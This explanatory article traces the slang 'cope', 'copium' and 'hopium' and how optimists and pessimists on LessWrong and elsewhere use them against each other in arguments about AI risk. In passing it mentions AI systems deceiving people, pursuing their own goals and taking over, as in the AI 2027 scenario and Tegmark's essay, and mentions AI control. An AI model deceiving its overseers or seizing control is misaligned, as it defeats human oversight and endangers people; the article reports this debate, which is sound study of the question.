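# Accusations of "cope" and "hopium" in debates about AI risk

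## What "cope" and "hopium" mean and how they are used about AI

People debating the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes accuse one another of "cope" or "hopium". Both are slang for a belief held because it eases distress, whatever the evidence. For example, in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), the physicist Max Tegmark attacked a strategy under which the United States and its allies would race China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. Tegmark called this a "hopium" war because, in his view, we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He wrote that supporters of the race agree that such machines could take over, but predict that they themselves will stay in charge.

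Dictionaries define "hopium" and "copium" slightly differently. Grammarphobia's *Are ‘hopium’ and ‘copium’ nope-iums?* (2026) gives the Collins definitions, in which hopium is an imaginary drug that people take to keep up "an unrealistically optimistic outlook" and copium (cope plus opium) is one for people who stay "unduly optimistic in the face of defeat or disappointment". The noun "cope" leaves out the drug reference and can mean a "self-delusion one clings to in order to endure a hopeless situation", according to the Wiktionary definition that word researcher Garson O'Toole cites in *Word* (2026).

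Someone who calls a belief cope therefore claims both that the evidence doesn't support it and that the believer holds it for relief. The second claim can be true without the first. A frightened patient, for example, may expect to recover mainly because the alternative is unbearable, and may still have good odds. The writer Noah Carl, in *Yes, you're going to be replaced*, at first opposed the word because it seemed to mean only that the speaker disagreed. He later accepted it as meaning an attempt to justify a position "that you really should have abandoned". On that definition, the accuser must first show that the position should be abandoned. C. S. Lewis called the habit of skipping that step Bulverism.

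### Where the slang came from

The earliest example of "hopium" in Word Histories' *‘hopium’* (2026) comes from the London comic weekly *Fun*, which on 6 February 1864 named "Hope-ium" the best drug in the pharmacopoeia. In December 1873, a columnist in Yonkers, New York, asked who did not deal in "hope-ium" in such hard times. Both examples are puns more than accusations. The accusing sense is clear by 1988, in David Chidester's book about Jim Jones, the preacher whose followers died in the mass murder and suicide at Jonestown. Chidester used "hopium" in describing Jones's contempt for other people's gods, so the accusation was aimed at believers outside the cult. Twenty years later, American columnists used the word against supporters of Barack Obama, whose campaign poster carried the single word "Hope".

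"Copium" is newer, and its origin is less clear. Merriam-Webster's *copium* entry dates the first known use to 2000. O'Toole (2024), in *Blend*, found an English band called Copium in 1994 and a rapper's 2003 album of that name, though the album title stood for "Counting Other People's Money". O'Toole's first solid example of the current sense is a tweet from August 2014. The word spread through a picture of the cartoon character Pepe the Frog breathing from a tank of copium, which appeared on the message board 4chan in July 2019. According to Grammarphobia, people first used that meme to mock political losers who refused to accept defeat.

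The noun "cope" has a similar background. O'Toole found it in an October 2016 tweet whose author wondered whether a story about one college football team was "just a cope for rival fans". By August 2019 an Urban Dictionary contributor had linked the word to incels, an online subculture of men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. That entry, which Know Your Meme's *Cope / Seethe* reproduces, describes someone who rejects a harsh truth in favor of a less disturbing belief.

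When people accuse a football fan or a voter of "cope" for explaining away a loss, anyone can check that the team or candidate lost. Much of the argument about AI concerns outcomes that aren't known yet, so there is often no result to check.

### The argument the slang entered

Most of that argument is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. One of its main venues is LessWrong, a public forum for essays on reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would probably kill everyone. Pessimists here are people who think an AI catastrophe is likely, while optimists think it is unlikely or that alignment is tractable. Both words describe a person's beliefs about AI, not their temperament.

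Some optimists are insiders. Quintin Pope wrote *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) as an "alignment insider" who put the chance of doom at around 5%. He had noticed a complaint that optimists tended not to engage with the specific arguments of pessimists like Yudkowsky, and he set out to answer those arguments one by one. He also passed on the economist Robin Hanson's explanation that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop a private vocabulary that outsiders rarely bother to learn, so the outsiders' objections stay general. This matters for the charge of cope because, to insiders, an optimist who hasn't addressed the detailed case looks like someone avoiding it.

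### Plans, forecasts and denials

Writers apply the word to at least three different things, and it's worth keeping them apart because different evidence bears on each.

"Cope" can refer to an assumption in a safety plan. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (18 July 2024), by Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong site and uses the name Raemon, describes a complaint that Yudkowsky makes from time to time. Someone proposes a plan for dealing with AI, perhaps an alignment scheme that Yudkowsky thinks avoids the hard part of the problem, and the plan depends on a doubtful assumption. The planner then says that if the assumption fails we're doomed anyway, so we might as well assume it. Or, worse, the planner gives "cope-y reasons" for thinking that the assumption was never questionable.

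Only the last of these is cope in the strict sense. A planner who comes to see the assumption as a reasonable worldview has changed a belief because the plan needed it. A planner who says "we might as well assume it" is making a bet and can still keep the odds in mind. One such bet may be sensible, but if a plan needs four such assumptions, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, it has a one in sixteen chance of working. A planner who has stopped keeping track won't notice this. Raemon also mentions a complaint from the other side, where some people say Yudkowsky is simply a gloomy person.

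Forecasts that AI will go well draw the same charge. Tegmark uses "hopium" for the prediction that the winners of the AI race will keep control of what they build. Most of *The Hopium Wars* is ordinary argument, though. Tegmark says that companies mostly train chatbots not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He notes that the tobacco and oil industries have made self-serving arguments to avoid regulation, but declines to analyse whether the case for racing is another. The replies also addressed the substance. One reader went through the paper Tegmark had cited on deceptive AI and concluded that only two of its examples gave any evidence for his claim.

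The podcast *Doom Debates* uses the slang more freely. Its host, Liron Shapira, puts the chance of annihilation by AI at 50%, and the blurb for the episode *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us” Arguments* invites listeners to judge whether "AI boosters are just serving sophisticated cope". In another episode, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira takes a university student, Liam Robins, through possible reasons to expect survival, with a probability for each. The episode listing has 20% beside the hope that aligning a superintelligence turns out to be tractable. The hope that an unaligned superintelligence would show mercy, which hardly anyone in the conversation was defending, is listed at 1% with the words "just cope".

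Critics also use "cope" to describe denial of what AI systems can already do. Around the end of 2025, the alignment researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel complained on LessWrong of "an incredible amount of cope" about current abilities, including among people who work on AI safety. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that a well-prompted AI answers nine in ten queries better than 99% of people would, and suggested that people deny this out of wounded pride, because they can't bear for humans to lose their place at the top of creation.

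Readers disputed the facts. One asked how anyone had measured the intelligence in question. Another, a self-described "hardcore doomer", reported that leading models still failed simple visual tasks any child could do, and that their code needed close expert supervision. So someone can have a low opinion of current systems without being optimistic about future ones, and an accuser who treats all three targets as one attitude will misdescribe such people.

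### The quarrel over "AI denialism"

Outside LessWrong, some writers use the more clinical word "denial" in a similar way. Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, asked in *The rise of AI denialism* (2025) why the public had come to believe that AI was stalling, its output was "slop" and the boom was a bubble. He answered that society was entering "the first stage of grief", denial, over the prospect of losing cognitive supremacy to machines. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, called attempts to play down the coming upheaval "little more than cope".

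In January 2026, the lawyer Richard Stevens replied to Rosenberg in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* Stevens distinguished denialism, which means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, from denial, a common psychological response to discomfort. He argued that Rosenberg had shifted from the first to the second without naming an actual denialist. Stevens called this "poisoning the well" because it prejudices readers against the critics before anyone has addressed their positions.

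Stevens is right that being wrong about AI and grieving over it don't imply each other. But Rosenberg began his argument with a factual claim, that AI was still improving at a stunning pace "by any objective measure", and a critic can check that part. Stevens gives "AI systems never improve" as an example of real denialism, and that is fairly close to the claim that progress has stalled.

That claim has held up poorly, since by late 2026 AI systems were proving long-open mathematical theorems and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone who said in 2025 that the technology had hit a wall was proved wrong within a year. Present ability is the easiest of the three targets to settle because the systems exist and people can give them tasks and check the answers.

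Some claims that are called denialism are harder to check. Mounk describes three kinds of denial: that AI is incompetent, that it is a "stochastic parrot" which merely predicts likely words, and that its economic effects will be small. A test can refute the first claim, but it can't show whether a system understands anything. Mounk responds to the parrot argument that the effects on the world will be the same either way. A critic could also be right that AI is a bubble but badly wrong about its capabilities, since share prices can collapse while the technology goes on to succeed, as Mounk points out happened with the internet after 2000.

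Forecasts about aligning a future superintelligence can't yet be tested this way, because there is no superintelligence to examine. Current models provide some evidence, but people disagree about how much. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* begins by noting that some people have grown more hopeful, partly because Anthropic's model Claude is "nice" and can reason about ethics to some extent. Sceptics still worry mainly that long training on extended tasks will produce systems that pursue their own goals. The author largely trusts current models, but admits this is mostly because they are too weak to seize power. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a system that could seize power would behave.

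Pessimists have the same difficulty. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or single text they could respond to. Defenders answered that some of the dangerous behaviour would not appear until systems were very capable, so the case for expecting it had to rest partly on logic. That may be so, but it also means that neither camp can point to a result that settles the debate, which makes it more tempting to explain why the other side believes what it does.

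### "Optimist" and "doomer" as identities

In late 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay "AI is easy to control". They argued that developers have advantages over a neural network that nobody has over a human being, such as being able to inspect it directly and control its training. In the discussion on LessWrong, Belrose referred to "the Optimist community", and some of the debate became about that phrase rather than neural networks.

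One commenter asked Belrose not to invent tribes, saying that most people who had thought about AI risk didn't see themselves as members of an optimist or pessimist community, and that their estimates didn't divide that way either. Rohin Shah had given a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention, Paul Christiano put the total risk at 10–20%, and Scott Alexander put it at about a third. Another commenter thought this was playing dumb, because the communities around LessWrong were plainly pessimistic and the optimist brand was a reaction to them. Both can be right, since a group that is pessimistic on average can still include an optimist like Shah.

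Another comment blamed the word "optimist", which can mean someone who thinks doom is unlikely or someone with a hopeful disposition. Because hopefulness is an attractive trait, people can start to feel that they ought to think doom unlikely, instead of trying to find out whether it is. Conversely, thinking doom likely can start to look like a personality defect. Accusations of cope, or of needing to believe in doom (a need the LessWrong writer Valentine has traced to trauma), are much easier to make about someone's personality than about their probability estimate.

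A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site for people who try to do good by evidence and calculation, made a similar case against "doomer". The writer argued that the label turns "given the evidence I have, I believe X" into a fact about who someone is, and that people mostly apply it to others. The word also has no settled meaning. The writer had taken it to mean someone who puts the chance of doom above about 80%, but people asked at a party understood it differently. The writer suggested using longer descriptions instead, because making it slightly less convenient to talk about people might push everyone back to talking about arguments.

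Beliefs do sometimes determine which group people belong to. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark later divided that community into two camps, one of them racing to superintelligence "safely". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that most of the movement was in the racing camp and no longer really identified with the movement.

The critic of "doomer" conceded that a short label is useful on X, where people try to be concise. The early examples of "cope" and "copium" that O'Toole collected there are a sentence or two long, too short to give reasons for the verdict. On LessWrong, the same words appear in essays, and the replies discuss the details. It is unknown whether this makes the accusation rarer or fairer there. There appears to be no published count of how often people use either word about AI.

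## The charge that optimists believe what comforts them

The most detailed version of this charge is about planners who face a problem that looks hopeless. They need a doubtful assumption to solve it, and they end up believing the assumption without new evidence. The accusers say these planners do this for comfort, because otherwise they would have to admit they have no plan.

### Yudkowsky's objection to convenient assumptions

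On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong saying that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment and should try to "die with dignity". Some readers took it for a joke because of the date. A colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, explained with his approval that only the title and one answer near the end were jokes. The colleague described the rest as a sincere attempt to guard against self-deception and motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion to be true affects how someone seeks or weighs evidence.

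In the essay, an imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and asks whether to act as if it will work, since everyone dies if it doesn't. The argument behind the question is reasonable. If some assumption must be true for anything anyone does to matter, planners lose nothing by preparing only for that case.

Yudkowsky replied that the argument could justify at most one such bet, and that people rarely stop at one. He also thought that betting on a particular piece of luck leaves people poorly prepared to use any other. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be because something unforeseen went well and people with an accurate view of their situation were ready for it. He expected desperate schemes to do harm, partly because their inventors can dismiss any objection by saying that humanity is doomed otherwise.

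He meant his definition of dignity to remove the temptation. He measured it by humanity's log odds of survival, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of surviving. A project that doubles the odds earns one unit of dignity, whether it raises the chance of survival from one in a million to about two in a million or from one in three to one in two. Researchers can take satisfaction in improving a tiny chance without having to believe it's large.

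Yudkowsky wrote that a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working in a field like this has no chance in practice. His colleague said that Yudkowsky didn't mean zero literally. Yudkowsky discounted the odds so steeply because AGI is unprecedented, the target is small, and nobody can fully test a system before facing the real danger. Those are good reasons to lower an estimate, but they don't determine how far to lower it.

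In an exchange with Rohin Shah, Yudkowsky argued more generally that any consistent account of how things will work gives a gloomier forecast than one made by freely combining the features someone would like. Shah replied that he didn't understand why this would be true of every consistent account.

Other readers accepted the warning but disliked its attitude. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants, for the sake of argument, that doom is very likely and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, and objects only that "dignity" is demotivating. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win, and playing to them means playing so as to win if one turns up. This closely resembles making a convenient assumption, but a good player still remembers how few outs are left in the deck.

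### Arnold's puzzle exercise

Raymond Arnold (Raemon), who passed on Yudkowsky's complaint in his July 2024 post, thought he had watched people make this mistake. While testing a planning workshop, he worked one-to-one with three fairly junior alignment researchers on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players push words around to change the rules. Players normally learn by moving things and seeing what happens. Raemon instead asked the researchers to write a complete solution first, guess how any unfamiliar part of the level would behave, and give each step a probability.

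All three participants looked at their level for a while and said it seemed impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they found another assumption they wouldn't normally have thought likely and gave it about 70% as well. Each did this three times, although one lowered the estimate to 60% on a later attempt, and all nine predictions were wrong.

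Raemon found it striking that people said they wouldn't normally believe the assumption, then almost immediately gave it a 70% chance of being true. He thought the number was low enough for "some plausible deniability" but high enough to make the plan look worth trying.

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated confidence matches their results, so about 30% of their 70% predictions should fail. If the nine predictions were independent, with eight at 70% and one at 60%, the chance of them all failing would be 0.3⁸ × 0.4, or about 2.6 in 100,000. With all nine at 70%, it would be 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000.

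The predictions probably weren't independent, though. Someone who misunderstands a level may get all three plans wrong for the same reason. If each participant counts as a single prediction, the probability is 0.3³, or about 1 in 37, which is still unlikely, but much less so. However, a person who has just been wrong at 70% confidence has a reason to lower the next estimate, and only one of the three is reported to have done so.

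With three people and no control group, it's also hard to say what caused the overconfidence. The same people might have been just as overconfident on levels that didn't look hopeless, which would make the wish for a solution a less likely cause. Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with other "young smart people" and also saw confident plans fail, including some held with 90% confidence, but he reports no comparison for that group either.

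Another problem is that puzzle designers make sure there is a solution, so a player who reasons "there must be a way, and this is the only one I can see" is partly right. Suppose a player would normally give an assumption a 10% chance of being true, and gives 20% to all other routes combined, including ones they haven't thought of. If exactly one route must work, the assumption's probability rises to 10/30, or about 33%. To justify 70%, the other routes would have to total only about 4%, which means the player must be nearly sure they haven't missed anything.

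One LessWrong reader objected that Raemon was attributing an error about alignment to people based on a game in which they had correctly assumed that success was possible. Another replied that the players were right about that but badly wrong about how to succeed. The reply fits the nine failures well. Nobody has guaranteed that alignment has a solution, so the same jump to 70% would be even harder to justify there. The exercise doesn't show how often researchers make that jump in their own work.

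Raemon later ran it with a mix of younger and more experienced AI safety people, several of them fairly pessimistic, and thought they did better overall than the first group. One got the plan right the first time. Another got it wrong but had given it a suitably low probability. A third, whom he calls Bob, gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance and failed all three. A well-calibrated person would do that one time in eight, so Bob may have been well calibrated. He had expected surprises but couldn't tell where they would come from, which shook him and left him doubting whether long-term planning was possible at all. Since this group differed from the first in both experience and outlook, the better results don't show that pessimism helped.

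Raemon's warning extends beyond optimists. He says theorists working on the hardest parts of alignment should be scared because they get little or no feedback on their ideas. Machine-learning researchers get plenty of feedback from current models, but it may not apply to superintelligent ones, and much of their work also makes AI more capable. People in policy can see some ways to use power without knowing whether those would help with long-term safety. A pessimist with a favourite theory or treaty could make the same mistake as an optimist with a favourite training method.

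Practicing calibration may not help much. Raemon got good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but the skill didn't transfer well to questions he cared about. He has more hope for researchers who list their basic assumptions and ask what they would do if those were wrong.

### Vaintrob's objection

The AI safety researcher Dmitry Vaintrob thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from the exercise. In his view, if they are bad at solving complicated problems on the first attempt, they should try to avoid having to. He complained that people around LessWrong usually like shortcuts but, for certain problems, frown on them and approve only of trying harder.

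Vaintrob thinks scientists get around the difficulty by noticing regularities and by exploring and testing ideas. When he played competitive chess at school, beginners made a fuss about planning moves without touching the pieces. Strong players in friendly games constantly moved the pieces to show each other what they meant.

After Raemon replied, Vaintrob said other posts had annoyed him more and that it was reasonable to be suspicious of people who plan badly but think they plan well. Raemon agreed that real plans wouldn't run neatly from start to finish, but he still wanted researchers to have a clear story of how their work would help with the hard parts.

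Vaintrob's advice works if people can recover from a failure and try again. Yudkowsky fears that a failed attempt to control a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. A pessimist could therefore call "we'll get several tries" another convenient assumption, while an optimist could reply that this is how engineering normally works. Which of them is right depends on how AI systems are likely to fail, and examining the planner's state of mind doesn't help answer that.

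### Psychological explanations of optimism

Some writers make the broader claim that people dismiss AI risk for psychological reasons, whether or not they have a plan. A LessWrong essay illustrated five such reasons with invented characters. Alan, a manager at a technology company, wants the career and the money, and his public relations department wouldn't let him speak freely anyway. Joep, a scientist, learned as a child to deal with pain by denying it, and now gets angry when a journalist asks about extinction. Ada, a young researcher, hears both of them speak confidently and skips her slides on AI risk. A podcast host can't picture an AI catastrophe, so he doesn't believe in one. Eli, a software developer, finds people who worry about AI too emotional and groups them with climate activists he already dislikes.

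Only Joep is clearly engaged in cope. Alan has money at stake, Ada is afraid of looking foolish, and Eli is judging an argument by the people who make it. The host may just need a better example. The characters are fictional, so they show how people could react in these ways but not how often they do. The essay's author also says that there are rational arguments for dismissing the risk and that the essay leaves them out.

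One reader reported that, before coming to believe in the danger, they had found the arguments for doom fairly convincing and had no coherent answer to them, but the conclusion "just sounded silly", like science fiction. That is a poor reason to reject an argument, though it has more to do with embarrassment than comfort. Telling such a person to stop coping misdiagnoses the problem, and a concrete account of how a catastrophe could happen would probably help more.

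### How optimists reply

Optimists often reply that their accusers have confused a belief with a mood. One LessWrong post about optimism and AI safety defined optimism as giving good outcomes more weight than they deserve and bad outcomes less, which makes every optimist biased by definition. Nora Belrose, who wrote "AI is easy to control" with Quintin Pope, answered that she and Pope used the word to mean a belief that alignment is easy, along with a few ethical and political values.

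The post's author wasn't satisfied, and described how wanting to found a start-up had led them to weigh good signs more heavily than bad ones without noticing. The author would have expected more caveats if Belrose and Pope were really being neutral. Another commenter pointed out that people on LessWrong call themselves pessimistic all the time without facing this demand, and that a balanced look at the evidence can lead to a strong conclusion. The commenter was right. A lack of caveats may be a sign of overconfidence, but pessimists can be overconfident too.

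Belrose rejected a psychological explanation of optimism but planned to give one for pessimism. Belrose said that AI safety experts were self-selected for pessimism, and promised an "error theory" of why so many people were too gloomy.

A reader asked Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had written an essay giving reasons for hope, to list the truths he had left out because they didn't further hope. Hatfield-Dodds replied that he hadn't written the essay that way, and that hope is an "attitude to the facts, not a claim about the facts". He then listed some bleak beliefs. He found a 95% chance of human extinction in his lifetime credible, and a 10% chance of doom less credible than a 90% one. He also thought researchers were unlikely to understand the inside of AI systems well enough by the time they needed to. His one hopeful factual claim was that high confidence in near-certain doom is unjustified.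 Despite his hopeful tone, his estimates were gloomier than those of many people who worry about AI.

Pope replied mainly with arguments about the technology. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, for example, he addressed Yudkowsky's comparison between training an AI and human evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people ended up wanting things like ice cream, which didn't exist when their tastes evolved. Yudkowsky concludes that training a system towards one goal can leave it with another.

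Pope answered that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and its reward circuits, whereas AI developers can influence a system's values much more directly. He argued that people come to like ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding, so developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He conceded that this isn't easy, because the reward in modern training often comes from another learned system whose exact workings nobody knows.

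Readers can check each step of that argument, and no step assumes that something is true because we would be doomed otherwise. The argument may still fail for systems much more capable than today's. One critic of Belrose and Pope said it was unclear whether they meant AI far smarter than any human or only language models at roughly human level. The critic was also optimistic about the latter. A defender replied that human-level systems could help develop safety methods for their successors.

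Research on what the two sides say in public also suggests there is a real argument to answer. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests gave on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures, which is also what Vaintrob's advice depends on.

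Koçak and colleagues make no claim about anyone's motives, and they note that people's stated reasoning may differ from their private reasoning. Their study therefore doesn't rule out wishful thinking among optimists, whose wishes could easily influence their forecasts. But a critic who only accuses LeCun of wishful thinking hasn't explained why his forecasts are wrong.

Some hopeful writers admit that their critics may be right. *Success without dignity* sketches how humanity might avoid catastrophe without handling AI especially well, and grants that many readers will find the picture "vague, wishful and wildly unrealistic" and may be right. It also says that people will easily name ways the plan could fail, and lays the plan out from beginning to end partly so that they can push back. This is close to what Raemon asks for, since readers can see and count the assumptions.

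*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* says that casual optimists aren't doing a great job of arguing their case. Its author looks for a better argument than Claude's good behaviour, and bases it on the order in which AI abilities arrive. If progress is gradual, the first AI systems to transform the economy will be the least capable ones that could do it, and they may be quite stupid in many ways. The author has the impression that MIRI researchers doubted whether such useful systems could exist without dangerous abilities, and thinks language models are substantial evidence that they can. People could use these systems to help with alignment research before more dangerous ones arrive.

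In the comments, one reader objected that most of the risk comes from the much more powerful systems that would follow a few years later. Another argued that alignment research has so far done about as much to make AI more capable as to make it safe. The author agreed with the first reader and narrowed the claim, saying the evidence shows that automated alignment research and AI control (using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned) look viable, but not that alignment "will be solved by default". The author also called a 50% chance of doom reasonable and said that this source of optimism weakens as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding results.

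## The charge that pessimists need to believe in doom

Believing that AI will probably kill everyone isn't obviously comforting, so anyone who accuses pessimists of motivated reasoning has to explain what pessimists gain from the belief. Accusers have suggested money, attention, an excuse for neglecting ordinary life, the company of people who share the fear, and relief from an older pain unrelated to AI.

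The computer scientist Andrew Ng described financial motives for promoting fear of AI in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors with regulation, and that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed danger to attract investors, on the reasoning that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Other people, he wrote, could pose as saviours or sell help in complying with new safety laws.

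These are mostly reasons to talk about doom, whether or not the speaker believes in it. But Ng also described how talking about doom could lead people to believe in it. He had seen people give mild warnings, get praise or attention for them, and grow more alarmist. After a few steps in that direction, people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said.

The financial motive is more plausible for some pessimists than for others. A company can profit from fear if it offers a safe version of a dangerous product. Yudkowsky wants nobody to build superintelligence, so he has less to sell, though a frightening book still brings attention. Ng himself cautioned that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and said he would rather argue about a policy's effects.

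### Fear as an addiction

Valentine, who joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, wrote in his November 2022 post "Here's the exit" that people on the site were playing a kind of game powered by their fight-or-flight response. He thought anyone terrified of the end of the world was living in a mental illusion. He had played the game himself, and at his worst, in 2015 and 2016, he had a brush with severe depression and suicide.

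Valentine used "addiction" literally. In his account, someone distracts themselves from a sensation they can't bear, but its cause remains, so the sensation returns and the distraction becomes a habit. Alcoholics use drink as the distraction, and the people he had in mind used intense thought about AI. He advised them to notice when those thoughts came up, pause, and pay attention to their bodies for a few seconds, until they no longer needed the distraction.

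Valentine also proposed a test for whether you are perceiving reality accurately. You aren't, he said, if your body is in emergency mode over something but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes. One reader replied with the case of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless he opens a five-digit combination lock. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one per second takes nearly 28 hours, so no particular minute matters much, but the danger is real. Another reader answered that panic wouldn't help the prisoner. That's true, but the prisoner is still right that he's in danger. Valentine said several times that he wasn't denying the risk from AI.

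Some readers recognized themselves. One said it would have been tremendously good advice for them earlier, and that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another said they had often used thinking about AI strategy as an escape, and that being able to stop had been a key step towards making progress on the problem.

Others said their experience was nothing like this. One expected AGI to wipe out humanity but felt none of what Valentine described. Another agreed, saying they would much rather build new things than prevent disasters and were disappointed that circumstances didn't allow it. A third had pictured the catastrophe to see whether they were hiding fear from themselves, and felt a calm sadness.

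Readers chose whether to comment, so their reports don't show how common the pattern is. If the commenters were honest, though, the pattern isn't universal. Valentine could answer that addicts often deny being addicted, but then no one's report could count as evidence against his claim.

Many critics objected mainly to Valentine applying his claim to everyone. One would have welcomed a post saying that some people feel strongly about AI because of a pain that began elsewhere. Another complained that Valentine had found a mistake in himself and assumed that everyone else was making it. A third agreed that fear leads to bad decisions, but pointed out that people do good work while they are still coming to terms with it. Valentine replied that he wasn't asking anyone to heal completely first, but he thought there was basically no point in someone working on AI risk until they had dissolved this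 one pattern, or could at least catch and stop it.

The distress could also come from the belief instead of causing it. One commenter quoted an account by someone who had talked with a few hundred people as they came to take drastic AI scenarios seriously. Some of them wondered whether they should ever buy hot cocoa again, now that the money could go to something important. Their belief seems to have come before their distress.

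### Trauma and the rival explanations

Valentine was more tentative in his second post, *Consider chilling out in 2028* (June 2025). His parents had lived through predictions of unbreathable air, population collapse and the end of the world in 2012, and his father thought people were projecting their fear of death onto the world. Valentine thought this was partly right but doubted that it was all about death.

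He asked readers to suppose that many very smart people had suffered some pain in infancy, before they had words or even a sense of time. That pain might then color how they see all of reality. An infant in pain wants to be held and can only cry. In his account, the adult "cries" by describing the world as horrifying, and feels a little heard when other people agree. But the adult still hasn't been held, so the crying gets louder.

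Valentine wrote that this process can pick out real problems. In the comments he put the chance that AI risk was all projection at close to zero, and guessed that the doom was "exaggerated but not fabricated". He worried that the exaggeration would distort what people did about the real danger. He also admitted that his theory, if wrong, might be hard to disprove conclusively.

Several readers found this easier to take than the first post, though one said it was still too much like Bulverism. Others offered themselves as counterexamples. One claimed to be grimmer and more traumatized than most people on LessWrong, yet expected advanced AI much later than most of them. Another had a lifelong anxiety disorder and wasn't very worried about AI. Valentine answered that most trauma doesn't produce alcoholics either, and that it might take a particular combination of trauma type, coping habits and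 opportunities in life. That may be true, but each added condition makes the theory harder to test.

He meant trauma as just one example of how people could fixate on doom whether or not it was coming, and commenters suggested others. Nate Showell argued that pessimism is itself a coping mechanism. If the world is about to end, nobody needs to deal with overdue bills or a sink full of dishes, and a person who avoids them can feel brave for facing the apocalypse. Showell thought this explained AI doom's appeal to many people better than infant trauma did.

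Behaviour alone won't confirm that a pessimist needs to believe in doom. Valentine had heard people say there was no point in saving for retirement. That could be an excuse, but someone who sincerely expected to be dead by then would say it too. Someone who gave up on such chores and also did nothing about AI would be stronger evidence. That doesn't describe the commenter who reported working 50 to 70 hours a week on his projects and said he would do the same if AI were 30 years away.

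The commenter who claimed to be unusually traumatized thought the real motive was company. People who work on something hardly anyone else believes in are lonely, the commenter argued, and worrying together about short timelines (forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon) gives them a shared vision, like "huddling around the fire" on a dark night. Another reader suspected that pessimists wanted to belong to a secret, specially enlightened group. A third recommended *When Prophecy Fails*, a study of a UFO cult whose members drew together after the apocalypse they predicted didn't happen. But that comparison only works if a prophecy has failed, and most of the forecasts in question hadn't come due.

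Some readers proposed ways to check the claim. One suggested using a standard mood questionnaire or heart rate measurements to see whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger, and whether treating their distress changes the belief. Valentine loved the idea but said he was poorly suited to carry it out.

Another reader compared how much attention topics get with how much they matter. The date when AI will arrive is more gripping than it is useful for planning, so a community driven by emotion would tend to talk about it too much. Research into the inner workings of AI systems is useful but not very gripping, so heavy investment in it would count against Valentine. The reader's impression was that some people are driven by emotion and others are not, and that the emotional group is probably the majority. That was a guess, and people may also talk about dates because dates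 are easy to argue about.

### The review proposed for 2028

Valentine wanted to settle the matter by agreeing on a date in advance. He proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", LessWrong should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He called this a collective "stop loss order", after an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. He suspected that talk about AI worked like a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising in pitch.

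He took the date from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published two months earlier. The scenario described AI development month by month and included an ending in which AI takes over. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the forecast was aggressive. He said most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they already expected to be alive and well in 2028.

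An uneventful January 2028 would therefore be weak evidence. Suppose it has an 80% chance of happening if the forecasts are sound and a 95% chance if distress produced them. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would then be only about 54% confident that distress produced the forecasts. A developer who worked with language models said 2028 was a terrible year for changing his mind, because "doom" and "fizzle" predicted many of the same things until then.

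Another commenter pointed out that how soon superintelligence arrives and how dangerous it will be are largely separate questions. If little changes by 2028, superintelligence may be further off, but we'd know no more about what it will do. The commenter said that building a superintelligence to find out is like pulling the trigger to see whether the gun is loaded.

Valentine conceded that he hadn't engaged with people's forecasts. He still asked what anyone could observe by 2028 that would distinguish a worsening situation from a community that always feels things are getting worse, and nobody gave him a clear answer.

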